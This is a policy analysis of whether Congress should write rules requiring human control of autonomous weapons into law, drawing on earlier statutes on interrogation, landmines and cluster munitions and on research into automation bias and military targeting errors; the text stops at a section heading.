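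Congress did pass a weaker provision in the defense policy act for fiscal 2025, which made it US policy that AI "should not compromise" the integrity of nuclear safeguards. These include checking that orders really come from the command authorities, and "the principle of requiring positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision. The provision forbids no particular act and sets no penalty, so it is hard to see how anyone could break it. Unlike the 2022 policy, it does not expressly cover the information a president receives before deciding.

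The Senate committee's draft of the fiscal 2027 act would categorically forbid the use of AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to Arms Control Today. For other weapons, Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the draft would forbid lethal force only "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". Officials could therefore argue about how much judgment is appropriate before a drone attacks a tank, but no amount of human supervision would make it legal for a machine to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

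The ban would still allow AI a large role before the decision. It does not cover the use of AI to choose nuclear targets, which Senator Gillibrand's bill would prohibit. The wording that Arms Control Today quotes does not cover early warning either. A president might have less than ten minutes to respond to a report of incoming missiles, and could do little in that time to question the software's assessment. The decision would legally be the president's even if the software had largely determined it.

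On July 14, the Senate failed to end debate on taking up the draft, voting 50–46 in favor when 60 votes were needed. The Senate Armed Services Committee did not mention the nuclear ban when it announced the December compromise, so it is unclear from the announcement whether negotiators kept the ban.

Even if the ban on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons becomes law, it will be a weak test of what codifying a policy can do, because no one in the Pentagon is known to want AI to make that decision. The law could stop a future administration from reversing the policy, but it would not take away anything commanders now rely on.

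### Interrogation

For decades the Army has listed its approved interrogation methods in a field manual. Until 2005 the manual was only military doctrine, and the secretary of defense could approve other methods. In December 2002, Donald Rumsfeld approved methods including stress positions and the removal of clothing for use at the Guantánamo Bay prison. He withdrew the approval six weeks later, after the Navy's top civilian lawyer objected, and issued a different list in April 2003. A year later, photographs of American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq became public.

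The Detainee Treatment Act of 2005 limits interrogations of anyone in the Defense Department's custody to the methods listed in the Army manual. Senator John McCain, who had survived torture as a prisoner of war in North Vietnam, added this limit to the defense spending bill, and the Senate approved it 90 to 9. President George W. Bush had threatened a veto but signed the act, adding a statement that he would interpret it consistently with his powers as commander in chief.

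The act still let the Army revise the manual, so the Army could in principle have added harsh methods. The Pentagon considered putting some methods in a classified section, but dropped the idea after senators objected. The manual it published in September 2006 was stricter than the old one. It listed 19 methods, one of them restricted to certain prisoners, and explicitly banned waterboarding, forced nudity and the use of dogs.

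The manual did not bind the CIA. The 2005 act protected the agency's prisoners only through a general ban on "cruel, inhuman, or degrading" treatment. In July 2007 Justice Department lawyers concluded that the CIA could obey that standard and still slap prisoners or keep them awake for up to four days. Military interrogators could not have used the same argument, because neither method was on the manual's list.

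Congress voted in 2008 to apply the manual to the CIA. President Bush vetoed the bill, and the House fell short of the two-thirds majority needed to override him. President Obama applied the manual to the CIA by executive order on January 22, 2009, two days after taking office. The order took effect immediately, but any later president could have revoked it.

McCain and Senator Dianne Feinstein therefore put the limit into the defense policy act for fiscal 2016, and the Senate approved their amendment by 78 votes to 21. The limit covers prisoners held by any American agency in an armed conflict, although the FBI and other law enforcement agencies may use their own lawful, noncoercive methods. The president cannot waive it. Because the Army could rewrite the manual, Congress also required the secretary of defense to review it every three years, barred revisions that involve the use or threat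 of force, and required that any revision be made public 30 days before it takes effect.

The autonomous weapons bills raise the same problem when they refer to Directive 3000.09. Slotkin's bill would hold some uses of AI to the 2023 version even after it became outdated, while Barrett's amendment would allow for a revised definition. None of the bills takes the approach of the 2015 interrogation law, which lets the executive update its manual but forbids certain changes.

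During the 2016 campaign, Donald Trump promised to bring back waterboarding and "a hell of a lot worse". In January 2017, newspapers published a draft order that would have revoked Obama's and started a review of whether the CIA should resume its interrogation program. Trump never signed it, and even if he had, the 2015 statute would still have applied, as McCain pointed out at the time. The statute made a return to waterboarding much harder, but it may not have been what prevented one, because the new defense secretary, James Mattis, also opposed torture and Trump said he would defer to him.

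### Landmines

American policy on anti-personnel mines has changed direction with almost every change of party in the White House. In 1996 President Clinton stopped the use of mines that stay active indefinitely, except in Korea. He later promised to give up all anti-personnel mines outside Korea by 2003 and, by 2006, to join the international treaty banning them if the military found alternatives. President Bush abandoned those goals in 2004. He decided to phase out the long-lasting mines everywhere, but let troops anywhere use mines that destroy or deactivate themselves.

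In 2014 President Obama again limited the use of all anti-personnel mines to the Korean Peninsula. The Trump administration lifted that limit in January 2020 and let regional commanders approve self-destructing mines elsewhere. President Biden restored the limit in June 2022. In December 2025, Secretary Hegseth ordered the department to drop Biden's limit and gave it 90 days to write a new policy.

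These policies specified a type of mine and where troops could use it, precisely enough that an officer could easily have told whether a minefield in Poland complied. The next administration could still replace them. Bush's policy lasted ten years, and Trump's first one lasted less than two and a half.

The export rule was far more stable. In 1992 Senator Patrick Leahy and Representative Lane Evans won a one-year moratorium on selling or transferring anti-personnel mines to other countries. The Senate voted 100–0 the next year to extend it, and Congress kept extending it. The last extension, passed in 2007, ran to October 2014. The moratorium had no presidential waiver and stayed in force for 22 years under four presidents.

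Part of the difference is that an export ban had little effect on the American military. But in 1996 Congress tried to restrict American troops themselves, passing a one-year moratorium on the use of anti-personnel mines that was to begin in February 1999. The law exempted marked and monitored minefields along national borders and in demilitarized zones, so the mines in Korea could have stayed. The Pentagon objected anyway, and Congress changed the law in 1998, so the moratorium never took effect.

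The export moratorium apparently lapsed in 2014. Obama's policy that year also restricted transfers, so Congress may have seen less need for the statute. In 2024, Biden approved sending anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, which was losing ground to Russian infantry. He had to make an exception to his own 2022 policy, but he seems not to have needed one from Congress.

### Cluster munitions

A cluster munition is a bomb, rocket or shell that opens in the air and scatters dozens or hundreds of small explosives, called bomblets or submunitions. Some of these fail to explode on landing and can kill people who find them years later. In May 2008, 107 countries adopted a treaty that bans most of these weapons, but the United States did not join.

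Three weeks later, Defense Secretary Robert Gates signed a policy that set a deadline instead. After 2018, American forces could use only cluster munitions that left no more than 1% of their bomblets unexploded in the conditions they were intended for. Until then, a regional commander had to approve the use of any that performed worse. Nearly all of the stockpile exceeded the 1% limit, so the policy gave the military ten years to buy replacements.

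The Defense Department did not buy enough of the safer cluster munitions. On November 30, 2017, thirteen months before the deadline, Deputy Secretary Patrick Shanahan replaced Gates's policy. The department was worried about a war with North Korea and did not want to give up its old weapons before it had replacements. The new policy let regional commanders keep approving the old weapons until enough safer ones were available, with no end date. Gates's rule had set an exact number and given ten years' notice, but it ended before its main requirement took effect. A deputy secretary was able to end it alone, and an official of the same rank signed the current Directive 3000.09.

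Congress had meanwhile put the 1% figure into law for exports. Since December 2007, spending acts have barred the government from transferring cluster munitions that leave more than 1% of their bomblets unexploded. The recipient must also agree to use them only against clearly defined military targets, and not where civilians are known to be present.

Congress can renew a yearly limit like this for many years. The Senate committee's fiscal 2027 draft, reproduced in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), would extend four limits on Guantánamo, including one on moving detainees to the United States.

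In July 2023 Biden decided to send Ukraine artillery shells filled with bomblets, because it was running short of ordinary shells. The Pentagon put the bomblets' failure rate at no more than 2.35%, more than twice the legal limit. The export rule had no waiver of its own, so Biden instead used the Foreign Assistance Act of 1961, which lets a president provide military aid despite other laws, within yearly dollar limits, if he finds that it is vital to national security and consults Congress. A week later the House rejected an amendment to block the shipments, by 276 votes to 147.

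The transfer went ahead, but the statute forced the president to take responsibility for an exception. Ukraine also promised in writing not to fire the shells into cities and to record where it used them, so that crews could clear the duds later. It might have made these promises without the American law, since it was fighting on its own land. Ukraine gave similar assurances the following year when Biden sent landmines, apparently without an export statute restricting the transfer.

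That waiver is a general power to set aside limits on foreign aid, so it could not exempt American troops from a statute on their own use of autonomous weapons. If Congress restricted exports of the weapons, however, a president might be able to use the waiver unless the statute said it did not apply.

### How far the cases apply to autonomous weapons

Statutes generally lasted longer than executive policies in these cases, but Congress may have codified rules that would have lasted anyway. It passed the limits on interrogation and landmine exports by huge majorities, and a president would probably have hesitated to abandon rules with such broad support even without a law. Landmines are the fairest comparison because the statute and the policies concerned the same weapon over the same years. Even there, the statute covered sales abroad, while the policies covered what American commanders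 could use in a war.

Executive policies can last without a statute. Directive 3000.09's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" has survived three changes of president since 2012. Unlike the limits on landmines, the standard has rarely forced the military to give up a weapon it wanted. A statute that merely repeated the standard might last for decades for the same reason.

The most useful warning about wording comes from the interrogation case, in which government lawyers interpreted a general standard as allowing harsh methods but did not interpret a list of permitted methods that way. "Appropriate levels of human judgment" is also a general standard, and lawyers would have at least as much freedom to interpret it. A rule requiring an operator to select each target, or a weapon to stop when its radio link fails, would be easier to apply and harder to reinterpret. The abandoned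 moratorium on using landmines suggests that such a rule would also meet more resistance.

None of the four cases involves a law that requires officials to approve a weapon before troops receive it. The Senate committee's draft would codify the Pentagon's review process for autonomous weapons, along with testing requirements and a list of prohibited uses, according to Breaking Defense's *SASC's $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026). The history of export bans and interrogation methods offers little evidence of whether officials would take such a review seriously, and they could follow every step and still approve an unreliable weapon.

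The technology also changes much faster. The interrogation manual that Congress codified in 2015 was nine years old, which caused little difficulty because interrogation methods change slowly. A testing standard for image-recognition software could be out of date within a year or two. Congress could reduce that problem by specifying the result it wants, such as an error rate no worse than a trained operator's, and letting the department choose the tests. The cluster munition rules set a requirement of this kind. But a drone's error rate is harder to measure than the number of bomblets that fail to explode on a test range, because it depends heavily on the streets, weather and enemy the drone encounters.

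## Whether a human decision controls what the weapon does

Most proposals for controlling autonomous weapons require a person to judge, approve or supervise the attack, rather than setting an error rate. The assumption is that this person will stop mistaken attacks, but experiments and wartime records give it mixed support. People do catch a machine's mistakes when they have independent evidence and enough time, but armies often use the machine because they are short of both.

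Automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine more than its reliability justifies, can lead a person to act on a system's wrong advice or to fail to act because the system raised no alarm. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a system's advice despite good evidence that it is reliable. Either can make human approval useless, because an officer who approves everything has no effect on what the weapon does, and one who refuses at random makes an accurate system worse.

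### Experiments with machine advice

Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran the widest test, surveying 9,000 adults in nine countries for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. In each of ten rounds, participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was their own side's or the enemy's. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then offered an opinion, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer.

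Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. After advice from an AI, the predicted rate of switching was 20% for people who knew least about AI, 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those who knew most. Moderate knowledge of AI seems to make people the most trusting of it. People switched less than two percentage points more often when the researchers described the AI as extensively tested instead of still in testing, a surprisingly small difference.

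Future officers were less likely than the public to follow wrong advice from an AI. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compared 236 West Point cadets, who did the same task in May 2025, with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where people could check the aircraft against a guide, cadets switched to the AI's wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. Those percentages are of all trials, including those in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the estimated rates, adjusted for skill and AI background, were 8.3% and 18.2%. Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when told that the adviser was well tested, as a sensible user should.

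Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that aversion is the more common error. The 45% figure is probably too high, because the number of trials roughly matches the expected number of all easy rounds with AI advice, including those in which the person had already answered correctly and had nothing to change.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found far more deference. Their participants, 135 at a university and 423 online, saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, marked as enemy or civilian. They then had to recall how one of them was marked and decide whether to fire a missile at it. A robot gave a random opinion. When it disagreed, people reversed their identification in 58% of cases at the university and 67% online. Their accuracy fell from 72% to 54%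 at the university and from 65% to 41% online, which is below the 50% expected from guessing.

This was a memory test for civilians, and Holbrook and colleagues did not mean it to resemble real targeting. But experts with time to look can also defer to a machine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a medical review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced readers, the figure fell from 82% to 46%.

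Advice can also sway moral choices. In *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues had 62 American cadets work for three months with a robot or human adviser, then asked them how to trade soldiers' lives against civilians' in an imaginary war. The adviser recommended minimizing total deaths, even if more civilians died, and 30 cadets changed their answers. It then recommended protecting civilians, and 28 of the 30 changed again. The robot and the human had almost the same influence. The study had no group that answered repeatedly without advice, so some cadets may have changed their answers only because someone asked them again.

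The largest experiment with military participants, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), found distrust instead. In it, 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a close copy of a real targeting system to judge proposed strikes. The abstract, in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially when a strike would do a lot of collateral damage. Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software, and that more detailed information closed the gap.

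This is good evidence against the common claim that soldiers trust software more than they trust each other. But soldiers who approve fewer of the AI's strikes don't necessarily catch its mistakes, because the strikes they refuse may be the correct ones. People may also be more careful when they know researchers are watching.

The results conflict less than they seem to, because the tasks gave people different ways of checking. Cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide. Holbrook's participants had only a memory of a flashing image, and those who gave in to the robot had been less sure of themselves from the start. The radiologists fit this explanation less well, since they had the whole mammogram in front of them and many still deferred. Having the evidence on the screen helps, but people may still not weigh it independently.

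### The Patriot shootdowns and the USS *Vincennes*

In 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two allied planes, even though their crews were there to prevent such mistakes. Patriot's software had classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and an American F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. The two planes were among 11 targets that American Patriots engaged during the invasion of Iraq.

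British investigators found that the crew who fired at the Tornado had about a minute to decide, and that the software would probably have reclassified the plane if they had waited. A person decided to fire, so the attack would have satisfied a rule that requires human approval.

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a study of the shootdowns for the Army Research Laboratory, blames the crews least. Tests before the war had shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the crews' training and procedures never reflected this. Patriot units had a culture of "trusting the system without question". They practiced routines instead of judgment, and the Army tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the officers' skill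 at tracking aircraft had also declined because their training had focused on ballistic missiles for 12 years.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the secretary of defense, found other causes. The electronic system by which planes identify themselves performed very poorly. A battery often had weak links to other radars and headquarters, so the crew had little independent information to check the screen against. There were also about 41,000 allied flights but only nine enemy missiles that threatened defended areas. Software that mistook one flight in 10,000 for a missile would therefore raise about four false alarms for every nine real ones.

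In July 1988, the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The mistake was mainly the crew's. Kahn and colleagues cite the case as an example of algorithm aversion, because the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified an airliner and the crew rejected its output.

The Navy's own investigation suggests that the crew failed to take in the computer's evidence, rather than weighing it and rejecting it. The recorded data showed an aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but crew members reported a fighter descending toward the ship. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and investigators thought that stress and the expectation of an attack had distorted how the crew read their displays.

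Human approval therefore failed in both cases. The crew that shot down the Tornado believed incorrect information from their computer, while the crew that shot down Flight 655 misread correct information. Training people to be more skeptical of computers could have saved the Tornado, but would not have saved the passengers on Flight 655.

### Lavender

In April 2024 the magazine +972 published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, the system that proposed people in Gaza as targets. They said it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to check that the person was a man. The officers also said the army had checked a sample, found the software wrong about 10% of the time, and used it anyway. A commentary in Responsible Statecraft concluded that the officers gave the algorithm's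 decisions only "a veneer of authorization".

The Israeli military replied that it has no AI system that identifies terrorists. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must independently check that each target is lawful. An article in the legal journal JUSTICE also says that the military has procedural safeguards and encourages critical use of such systems. Kahn and colleagues, citing later Washington Post reporting, think the claim that operators had only seconds was probably wrong. They think Lavender's results reflected how much certainty commanders demanded before a strike.

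The military could settle much of this by publishing how long officers spent on each target and how many they rejected, but it has not. The interviews are anonymous but detailed, and they come from people who used the system. The military's statement describes what its rules require, which may differ from what officers did under pressure.

If Kahn and colleagues are right, the important human decisions came earlier, when commanders set the software's confidence threshold and the number of civilian deaths they would accept. The NZ Herald reported a former Israeli military lawyer's account that the accepted ratio in 2014 was one civilian for a high-level militant. Breaking the Silence, an Israeli group that collects soldiers' testimony, said that in the Gaza war it was about 15 civilians for a low-level militant. The Israeli military says its assessments comply with the law of armed conflict.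 A commander who changes that ratio affects far more people than an officer who reviews one name, and rules about approving individual targets don't cover the commander's decision.

A careful check can also fail if it relies on the same bad information as the software. On the first day of the 2026 war with Iran, an American missile hit an elementary school in Minab. Global Security Review's commentary *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle*, which is not an official finding, attributes the strike to outdated intelligence about a nearby military compound and says people had validated it with satellite imagery.

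### Attacks too fast to approve

A ship's radar can't detect a missile flying just above the water until it comes over the horizon, typically about 28 kilometers away. A missile just below the speed of sound covers that distance in about 90 seconds, and one three times as fast covers it in about 30. The crew must detect the missile, identify it and fire early enough to try again if the first shot misses. One officer might manage this for a single missile, but probably not for six that arrive together from different directions.

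People still decide when to switch such a weapon to automatic and when it must hold fire, but they must decide before they know what will fly into range. Even the power to stop the weapon may give them little control. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* cites research on existing weapons that work so quickly that their operators feel overwhelmed.

After the 2003 shootdowns, the military barred Patriot crews from using the fully automatic mode, according to Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*. That made sense in a war with thousands of friendly flights for every enemy missile. The Defense Science Board also wanted operators to have more control, but acknowledged that heavy missile attacks would need a largely automatic design. The right level of automation depends on the mix of friendly aircraft and enemy missiles, so a law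 that required approval for every shot would be safer on most days but disastrous during a heavy missile attack.

### Jammed drones in Ukraine

An ordinary attack drone sends video to its pilot and receives commands by radio. Jamming is often strongest near the target, and hills or buildings can also block the signal as the drone descends. In February 2025 the Royal United Services Institute, a British defense think tank, reported that 60 to 80% of Ukraine's small piloted attack drones failed to reach their targets, and jamming was one of the main reasons.

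Ukrainian units have responded with software that takes over for the last part of the flight. The pilot marks a vehicle on the video, and the drone tracks it and dives even if the link fails. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in 2025 that such guidance could raise the hit rate from 10–20% to 70–80%.

This practice keeps most of the value of human approval. A drone flying at 100 kilometers an hour covers the last 500 meters in 18 seconds, so little is likely to change between the pilot's decision and the explosion. But the pilot can no longer call off the dive if a soldier raises his hands in surrender during that time.

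A drone that loses its link before anyone has marked a target can return, land, destroy itself or look for a target alone. Only the last option lets it complete its mission, and then the only human decision is the one to launch it, perhaps an hour earlier. Jamming therefore gives armies a strong reason to move from software that follows a target a person has chosen to software that chooses the target itself.

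### Reported attacks without human approval

The best-known reported case of a weapon attacking without a human decision is also one of the weakest. In March 2021, a UN panel of experts reported that drones and autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2 had "hunted down and remotely engaged" forces loyal to the Libyan commander Khalifa Haftar that had retreated from Tripoli in 2020. The panel described the weapons as programmed to attack without a data link to an operator.

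The panel did not report that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone, or establish which mode the drone was in during any particular attack. Many news reports nevertheless took its account to mean that a machine had killed people on its own for the first time. The word "remotely" suggests an operator, and the manufacturer says that an operator has to select the target and confirm the attack. The report is good evidence that someone used the drone in Libya, but not that the drone chose its own targets there.

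In October 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker told New Scientist that its Scout drone had attacked Russian vehicles without human oversight, on a small scale. This claim is more direct, but Saker has an interest in making it because it sells autonomous drones, and no independent investigator has confirmed a specific strike. The evidence on Russia's V2U is no stronger, since it comes mainly from Ukrainian intelligence and captured electronics.

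Attacks by defensive weapons in automatic mode are much better documented. According to Paul Scharre, the American Patriot battery that mistakenly shot down the American F/A-18 in 2003 was in automatic mode when its crew received an order to ready the launchers, and it fired without a separate human decision. The pilot was killed, so a weapon has very probably killed a person without a human approving that specific attack.

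### When approval becomes nominal

Software can propose targets much faster than people can check them. Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander in the Middle East, wrote during the Iran war that humans will "always make final decisions" on what to shoot. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes him and reports that with the Maven system, 20 people did targeting work that took 2,000 in 2003. The software may have replaced mostly clerical work, but some of the 1,980 people no longer needed may also have noticed mistakes.

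A human's final decision stops being a real one when there is too little time to check each target properly. The minutes available for each target equal 60 times the number of reviewers, divided by the number of targets per hour. Suppose one reviewer needs ten minutes to confirm who or what the target is, look at a recent image and estimate how many civilians are nearby. Five reviewers can then check 30 targets an hour.

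| Targets proposed per hour | Time available for each | Share that can get a ten-minute check |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 minutes | All |
| 30 | 10 minutes | All |
| 42 | 7 minutes | 71% |
| 120 | 2.5 minutes | 25% |
| 900 | 20 seconds | 3% |

The third row, 42 an hour, is the pace of the reported 1,000 attacks in the first day of the Iran campaign, if each attack had one target. At that pace, seven reviewers on duty could give each target ten minutes, and 21 could give each half an hour. This arithmetic doesn't support Responsible Statecraft's assertion that people cannot verify enough targets for 1,000 strikes a day. The number of strikes can't show that approval was nominal without the number of reviewers, which the military has not published.

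Errors grow much faster than the number of targets once reviewers fall behind. Suppose that 10% of the software's proposals are wrong, that reviewers can properly check 30 an hour and catch 80% of the errors in those, and that they approve the rest unchecked. At 30 targets an hour, the software makes 72 mistakes in a day, and the reviewers miss about 14. At 120 an hour, it makes 288 mistakes, and the reviewers still catch only about 58, so the other 230 go through. Four times as many targets lead to 16 times as many wrongful attacks, although a person has formally approved every one.

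These numbers are illustrative. Better software might make fewer mistakes, or organize the evidence so well that a proper check takes three minutes. An army could also delay approving targets until someone has checked them. That would keep the human decision meaningful however fast targets came in, but some targets would move before anyone checked them, and commanders under fire would be tempted to shorten the check.

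Even perfect review would not limit the number of lawful attacks. Shereshevsky considers this the more serious danger, though his argument is theoretical. The law of war permits attacks on military targets but doesn't require them, and armies have often held back partly because they could not find more targets. In his example, people might identify 100 lawful targets in a year, while an AI could propose 50 a day. Even if reviewers approved each one correctly, the city under attack would suffer far more destruction. One remedy he mentions is to presume that a strike based on such software is illegal if the expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed numerical limit.

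### What makes review effective

The best-supported feature is a source of information independent of the system under review. The cadets who resisted wrong advice had a guide to check it against, while an isolated Patriot crew had little but its own screen. Some lawmakers want to require independent confirmation of AI-proposed targets for this reason. A second officer who opens the same outdated file adds almost nothing, so the confirmation must rely on different information.

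Researchers also recommend that people commit to a judgment before they see the machine's. Holbrook and colleagues suggest a period of deliberation first, or showing the AI's opinion only on request, and cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which similar measures reduced overtrust. But their own participants answered before the robot spoke, and most still reversed their answer when the robot disagreed. Those participants were guessing, so answering first may still help people who have good evidence.

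Reviewers need to know where the system fails. The Patriot crews didn't know this. The cadets' response to information about testing suggests that people with some training will use that information. Experience also helps, though even the most experienced radiologists misread more than half the mammograms when the AI was wrong.

Training should include a machine that makes mistakes. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research in which people made more automation errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. Users may therefore become less prepared for rare failures as the software improves. Hawley reports that after the Patriot shootdowns, the Defense Science Board called for training with confusing scenarios and "unbriefed surprises". An army could also insert known false targets into the queue during daily work, with a block that prevents any actual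 attack. No published military experiment appears to have tested this.

The evidence on AI explanations is mixed. In *Black Box Warfare*, explanations reduced soldiers' distrust of the AI and led to more thoughtful evaluation. But Kahn and colleagues warn that simplistic explanations can encourage misplaced trust, and *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a medical review, makes the same point about images that highlight what the software supposedly detected. The original video, with its date, is more useful to a reviewer than a sentence explaining the software's confidence level.

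Rest also matters. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition*, an experiment on detecting undersea threats, automatic cues did not improve alert people's performance, and tired people became more confident in their false alarms. An officer at the end of a 12-hour shift may therefore be confident that a threat exists when it does not.

Armies can measure whether their reviewers make a difference. The review of thyroid diagnosis recommends recording the doctor's first judgment, the AI's output and the final decision, then counting how often the AI led the doctor from a right answer to a wrong one and how often the reverse happened. A targeting cell could record the same three things. If its officers approved 1,000 targets in a row, the planted false targets would show whether the software was excellent or nobody was really checking.

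## Arguments for and against putting the human-control rule in statute

The White House opposed the House's provision on autonomous weapons partly because human involvement is hard to measure. Section 1524 of the House defense bill would make the Defense Department rewrite Directive 3000.09 to include requirements for human responsibility, testing and audits. The Office of Management and Budget's *Statement of Administration Policy H.R. 8800* (2026), released the day before the House passed the bill, called the section imprecise. It objected to metrics for qualities such as the degree of "human involvement", and to similar limits on decision-support systems. It also predicted that the section would "discourage innovation" and delay weapons that could save American lives.

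The complaint about imprecision also applies to the Pentagon's own rule, since "appropriate levels of human judgment" is at least as vague as "human involvement". Congress could write a more exact rule, such as a minimum time to review each target, but the Pentagon would presumably object to that even more. The complaint about metrics is fairer, because counting a crew's actions per shot reveals little about whether its commander was right to switch a Phalanx gun to automatic. It is weaker for targeting software, because a unit can measure how often its officers catch errors planted to test them.

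The Defense Department also maintains that the directive already keeps people responsible. In its June statement to NOTUS, it placed responsibility for the lawful use of AI with "the human operator and the chain of command". If that describes current practice, writing the rule into law should burden the department very little, but it is also less clear what the law would add.

### Lasting rules and outdated definitions

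The most common argument for a statute is that the executive can change a directive too easily. Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor at Caucasus International University in Georgia, told O'Shaughnessy and Oyer that officials can reinterpret, waive or "quietly" revise one without Congress. The department must tell the defense committees about any change within 30 days, so "quietly" is a little strong, but the committees can't block the change. A president needs majorities in both chambers, and usually 60 votes in the Senate, to undo a statute.

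The same obstacles would make a bad definition hard to fix. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that Congress consider codifying all or part of the directive, but want the department to keep some power to deviate from it in case the restrictions prove too rigid or become outdated. Researchers at CSIS already think the definition of an autonomous weapon should cover the software that selects targets. According to Just Security, autonomy may come to lie more in a network of connected machines than in any single weapon.

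One program might pick out a truck in satellite images, and another might assign a missile, which then flies to the truck's coordinates. The missile is an ordinary guided weapon, and neither program fires anything. If Congress had written the directive's 2023 definitions into statute, lawyers could argue for years about whether any part of this network was an autonomous weapon.

The core definition of an autonomous weapon is less likely to go out of date than one based on AI, because it depends on whether a person selects the target, whatever the technology. It fits both the Phalanx of the 1970s and Russia's V2U. The Slotkin, Schiff and Barrett proposals cover only weapons that use AI, so a drone that uses fixed rules to hunt radars might fall outside them. Testing methods will change fastest, and Congress could leave those to the Defense Department.

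Basumallik and colleagues also suggest a sunset clause, which would end a detailed statute after one or two years unless Congress renewed it. The clause would force lawmakers to revisit outdated wording, but it would defeat much of the purpose of passing a statute. A two-year rule enacted in December 2026 would expire a month before President Trump's term ends, and opponents could end it simply by blocking renewal. A permanent rule with a scheduled review would provide most of the benefit with less risk.

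Because Congress passes an NDAA every year, it can fix a flawed definition faster than in most areas of law, but it can also drop a rule in a bill hundreds of pages long. The House version for fiscal 2027 would eliminate roughly 40 reporting requirements, according to Field, and the Senate committee's version would repeal dozens of earlier provisions. A statute is therefore less permanent than its supporters sometimes imply. It is still harder to remove than a directive, because a president who wanted to drop the rule would need Congress to vote for the change.

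### Reports, waivers and secrecy

A statute can also help Congress see what the Pentagon is doing and respond to it. The committees already receive yearly lists of autonomous weapons and notices of waivers. If the law also set a standard, they could compare each weapon with it and question the officials who approved it. They can also withhold money for travel. Field found many travel restrictions in the Senate draft, which would lift them once officials met prescribed goals. In its July statement, the White House "strongly opposes" one such restriction in an unrelated section on navigation systems, so officials evidently notice them.

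Critics doubt that a statute would achieve much. In Responsible Statecraft's *Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI*, Roberto González, an anthropologist at San José State University, asks why Congress would pass a law that lets an under secretary such as Emil Michael approve high-consequence uses of AI, and what penalties anyone would face for breaking it. Michael Klare considers the exceptions in the Slotkin and Gillibrand bills "very strict" because senior officials would have to give a credible explanation, but he concedes that a determined Pentagon "will always find a way to get around Congress".

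John Ramming Chappell of the Center for Civilians in Conflict would rather have Congress vote to allow a weapon than let the executive waive a ban and report the waiver afterward. If Congress does nothing, the military can use the weapon under a waiver but not under Gillibrand's approach. Requiring a vote makes sense for a new offensive weapon that the military can plan years ahead, but it would be dangerous in an emergency, because Congress often fails to act for reasons unrelated to the weapon.

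The existing notice requirements have a gap that would be easy to close. The department must report how long it expects a waiver to last, but Basumallik and colleagues point out that it need not report an extension. A waiver from an earlier year might not appear in the yearly list either, so an "urgent" exception could continue for years after the committees last heard of it. The Senate committee's text adds to the uncertainty because it bans lethal force by autonomous weapons without appropriate human judgment, and drops the waiver that Slotkin's bill attached to that ban, but does not address the directive's separate waiver of the senior review.

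Secrecy limits what reports to Congress can achieve. Members can read a classified annex, but they can't easily ask an outside engineer whether its test results make sense, or build public pressure over what they learn. Even when a duty is unclassified, it can be hard to tell whether the department has carried it out. Congress told the department to set up a steering committee on advanced AI by April 1, 2026. Three months later, Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign of whether the committee existed, and the law did not require the department to announce it.

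The reports might also leave out harm to civilians. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) points out that most of the monitoring provisions cover technical failures, and few require reports of civilian harm. In early tests, the Maven system reportedly recognized only 30% of tanks in snowfall. A failure log could include that figure without showing whether a strike had killed anyone. None of the Senate bills consistently requires the military to assess the likely harm to civilians before it deploys an AI system, or to investigate after a strike in which AI played a part.

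The oversight argument therefore holds only when Congress wants to use what it learns. Senator Mark Kelly voted against the committee's bill in June even though it contained his own provision on human responsibility. He said, "We cannot write them another blank check," citing the bill's cost and the administration's lack of transparency, which he said it had shown by defying Congress in going to war with Iran.

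### A clear rule or a flexible standard

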